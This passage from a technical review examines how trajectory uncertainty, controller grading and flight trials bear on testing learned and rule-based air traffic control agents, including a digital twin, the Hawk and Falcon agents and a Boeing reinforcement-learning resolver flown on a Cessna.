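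Simulators usually generate climbs and descents with the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a performance model from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. BADA gives the speed, thrust and drag of each aircraft type at every altitude, and its energy equations turn these into one climb and one descent, so with the standard values every Boeing 737-800 descends in the same way.

Pepper and colleagues replace the fixed values with random ones based on recorded flights. They treat speed, thrust and drag as curves that vary with altitude, and describe each curve as an average plus a weighted sum of a few typical deviations. They then fit a statistical model to the combinations of weights that occur in real traffic. To generate a new flight, the twin draws one combination, rebuilds the curves and uses them to solve BADA's equations, which keeps the flight physically plausible. For cruise,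 it draws a speed from those that aircraft flew in the past. If each aircraft then keeps its speed, as the description suggests, the position error grows steadily, as in real traffic.

The twin also uses two winds. Agents can look up a forecast, but the simulated aircraft fly in a "true" wind that the agents never see. For past traffic, the forecast is the Met Office one that controllers had at the time, and the true wind comes from ERA5, a European reconstruction of the weather that combines observations with a numerical model. The difference between the two winds varies with place, height and time, so it is much more realistic than the single uniform wind in Badea and colleagues' experiment. Pepper and colleagues do not report how large the difference usually is.

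A crossed test for wind needs this arrangement. The twin simulates a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. Telling a 1% loss rate from 0.5% takes about 4,700 encounters per policy. At half an hour of simulated time each, one copy of the simulator would run them in about two days.

### Errors in real descents

The twin can also run without randomness to give a single most likely prediction, which an agent or a controller could use in place of BADA's. Pepper and colleagues tested this prediction on descending 737-800s, the most common type in the airspace, because descents are the hardest phase of flight to model. They started simulations from real positions, clearances and routes from one week in July 2019 and compared the results with what the aircraft did. The first two rows of the table give their mean absolute errors, and the other two are calculated from them.

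| | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Error in calibrated airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Error in rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |
| Equivalent error in true airspeed at 20,000 feet | about 21 knots | about 29 knots |
| Time for the descent error to reach 1,000 feet | 1 minute 46 seconds | 59 seconds |

Calibrated airspeed is roughly what the pilot's instrument shows. Aircraft move through the air faster than this at altitude because the air is thinner, so an aircraft descending through 20,000 feet at a calibrated 280 knots has a true airspeed of about 375 knots.

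An error of 21 knots is twice the error that used up the 1 NM margin in the right-angle crossing. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 27 knots, or 7% of the aircraft's speed. This lies between the 5% and 10% error levels in Pham and colleagues' experiment. The 10% level, their most severe, looked too harsh for cruise but is close to realistic for a descent. Badea and colleagues' simulator had no speed errors. For the Nanjing resolvers, the position error was capped at 1 NM, which an aircraft flying 21 knots slower than predicted would exceed in under three minutes.

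The errors in descent rate are the larger concern because none of these three groups simulated any. A typical descending 737 could be 1,000 feet, the vertical separation minimum, from its expected height in less than two minutes with the twin's prediction and in one minute with BADA's.

These errors are for the hardest phase of flight, and cruise errors are presumably smaller. The averages also don't show how long an error lasts. An aircraft that descends too fast at first and too slowly later will partly make up the difference.

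In other ways, the figures understate the error a resolver would face in operation. The simulations used the ERA5 wind, so they contain almost none of the error that a wind forecast would add. They also started with each aircraft's real clearance and route. Most of the error therefore comes from the aircraft and from how airlines fly them. Unknown intent would contribute only if the simulations left out instructions that controllers gave later.

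Better prediction is an alternative to training with errors. In the margin model, the margin needed for a given loss rate is proportional to the error. If speed were the only source of error, the twin's 27% improvement over BADA would allow a 27% smaller margin at the same loss rate.

Pepper and colleagues checked whether the randomly generated descents vary as much as real ones by comparing how long 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by a given time differed by at most 16 percentage points between the simulated and real flights, and the two sets of times differed by 32 seconds on average. They consider this good agreement. It is clearly better than giving every aircraft the same descent, but neither figure shows much about the fastest and slowest few per cent of flights, which matter most for safety. The generated speeds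 are also smoother than real ones, so a policy trained on them would encounter fewer abrupt changes.

### The argument against training on fixed trajectories

One of the two reasons Pepper and colleagues give for making the twin probabilistic is that policies trained on fixed trajectories do poorly in real traffic, a claim they did not test. The drone experiments support it for large, harmful errors in reported positions, but Vlaskin and colleagues found almost no effect from random position noise.

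The other reason is that a safety assessment has to include climb rates, speeds and delays that are unlikely but possible. Even if error-free training did no harm, someone would still have to demonstrate this in varied traffic.

### How controllers graded two agents

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers so that AI agents could take its exams. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that the college keeps hidden from candidates. An instructor watched every run, graded safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale, and explained the grades in writing. A separate assessor then used these reports to rate each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and a candidate had to be satisfactory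 in all four to pass.

Carvell and colleagues tested how far instructors agree by asking at least seven of them to score the same 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. They agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees. This level of agreement is enough to tell good runs from bad ones, but two instructors could easily disagree about a borderline run.

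The safety grade depends on more than keeping aircraft 5 NM or 1,000 feet apart. Trainees learn to give fail-safe clearances, which keep aircraft separated even if the controller gives no further instructions. Carvell and colleagues add that the plan should stay safe regardless of weather, pilot response time or any other relevant uncertainty.

If an aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path, a controller who predicts that they will pass 7 NM apart could clear the climbing aircraft straight to its final level. The fail-safe clearance stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed. Wind and speed errors then no longer matter, as long as the climbing aircraft levels off where it should. Controllers can also assign both aircraft headings, in which case a uniform wind does not change the distance between them.

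The two agents were Hawk, which follows a decision tree based on interviews with experts, and Falcon, which uses an evolutionary search to adjust each aircraft's planned waypoints and levels. Neither learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning. Their overall ratings in 2025 were:

| Agent and date | Areas rated satisfactory | Areas rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
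| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved because its developers acted on the written reports. In January, three aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, and the assessor found that Hawk's plans were short-term and did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts and moved aircraft into position earlier. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level, and the assessor noted that Hawk used safe intermediate levels until it was clear that an aircraft could go further.

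Carvell and colleagues mention only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones both times. If so, its developers had read reports on those exercises before Hawk repeated them, and some of the improvement may be specific to them. Pepper and colleagues describe the August result as close to a passing grade, which is generous because the missing grade is the one for safety.

Neither agent lost separation in the runs that the safety comments describe, but the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety and six in which Hawk had not ensured separation. Hawk also gave one unsafe clearance and only afterwards added the headings that would have made it safe. Most experiments on learned resolvers count only losses of separation, a measure that would have missed these problems.

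The assessments did not directly test how the agents cope with errors. Pepper and colleagues explain that the college exercises use a separate trajectory predictor, tuned to copy the college's own simulator, instead of the randomly generated flights. Carvell and colleagues leave exercises with probabilistic aircraft for future work. Wind is only partly in scope, and the user can switch it off if an agent cannot handle it. The instructors therefore had to judge what would have happened if something had gone wrong.

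Researchers could automate part of this judgement. After each instruction, a program could block all further instructions, simulate the next 15 minutes several hundred times with different winds, speeds and climb rates, and record how often the aircraft lost separation. This would test whether an instruction is fail-safe without waiting for a rare loss of separation, and it would work equally well for a learned policy, Hawk or MVP.

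### The learned agent on the same platform

For their paper on action-stacking, Carvell and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning on the London digital twin platform. The policy can turn either of two aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. A penalty for giving instructions in quick succession teaches it to bunch its turns together. When the trained policy is in use, a program queries it repeatedly before time advances and adds up the turns, so seven turns of 10 degrees become one instruction to turn 70 degrees.

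In 100 test episodes, this policy lost separation once. A policy that chose directly from 37 possible instructions did so nine times after a similar amount of training. The difference is probably not due to chance, although the comparison covers only one training run of each policy.

The policy still gave far too many instructions, averaging 81 per episode, or one every 22 seconds, for only two aircraft. When it only had to guide two aircraft along their routes, it gave about seven.

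As far as the paper describes, the training included none of the twin's uncertainty. Both aircraft are Boeing 757-300s at 30,000 feet and follow a simplified version of BADA. Only their routes and starting positions vary, and the positions differ by at most a few miles. The paper doesn't mention wind, speed differences or late responses by pilots.

A speed error would also be hard to detect from the network's inputs. The network receives the angles to the next two points on each aircraft's route, the distance from the route, the time since the last instruction, and the direction and distance from one aircraft to the other. It receives no speeds and has no memory of earlier positions. If one aircraft flew 20 knots slower than usual, the inputs at any moment could be identical to those in a normal encounter. The network could respond only as the positions changed, but with an instruction every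 22 seconds it would have many chances to do so.

The reward depends on how close the two aircraft would get without further instructions. This captures only part of the controllers' idea of a fail-safe clearance, because it assumes that both aircraft fly exactly as predicted. In one example, the policy still kept aircraft on opposite routes 18 NM apart. The penalty almost disappears beyond 10 NM, so the extra distance was probably a side effect of the route and the large turns, and the policy may not leave it in other encounters.

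### A learned resolver on a Cessna

The system in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* flew in 2021 on a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. Its developers, most of them at Boeing, demonstrated it at Grant County International Airport in Washington State.

The policy trained for the equivalent of about three years of flying in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The Cessna has to keep 1,000 metres from one intruder that never changes course, and then return to its route. The policy receives exact positions, speeds and headings. The simulator limits the Cessna to gentler turns than the real aircraft can make, so that the real aircraft can fly whatever the policy plans. This margin allows for the aircraft's performance but does not add any distance from the intruder.

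When an avoidance plan is needed, a program runs the policy forward in the training simulator and turns the resulting path into 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, each with an arrival time. The aircraft's existing controller then flies to them, so the policy doesn't steer the real aircraft directly. The result is a fixed plan for more than six minutes ahead, much like Pham and colleagues' single detour, unless a separate monitor triggers a new one.

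In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably unavoidable. The developers still consider the failure rate too high for the system to work alone, so they require an additional safety layer.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes the demonstration's setup. A second aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position. The neural network and a backup planner each generated a plan to avoid it. A monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether each plan would keep them well clear, and selected one. Cofer lists tests with various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network, but does not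 say which were done in flight.

Neither Cofer nor the developers' paper states the wind or the number of encounters, and the paper leaves the flight data to a separate publication. If the Cessna flew into a 10 metres per second (19-knot) headwind without correcting for it, after 400 seconds it would be 4 km behind its plan, four times the separation it has to keep. But the waypoints have arrival times, so the controller can speed the aircraft up to stay on schedule if it has speed to spare, and can steer it back if the wind blows it sideways. The system could therefore fly safely in wind even though the policy learned nothing about it. That is a sensible design, but a successful flight on a windy day would be evidence for the controller rather than the policy.

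The trial provides even less evidence about unknown intent. The paper gives no indication that the second aircraft turned without warning, and the developers leave changes of intent for future work. An intruder that flies straight behaves as intruders do in the training simulator, and its broadcast velocity already includes the effect of the wind.

The trial shows that a real aircraft can follow a learned policy's plan when another real aircraft supplies the position data. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 2% of encounters would take about 150 encounters in a row without a failure, probably far more than the trial included.

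Cofer also describes a mathematical check of a Boeing collision avoidance network that had flown in a controlled test with two small aircraft. The check used Marabou, a program that searches a whole range of inputs for any that break a stated rule. The network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction. But Marabou found cases in which the network did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder exactly at the minimum distance.

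A likely cause is that error-free training included few situations so close to an intruder. In real traffic, wind errors and unannounced turns would bring aircraft to the minimum distance more often.
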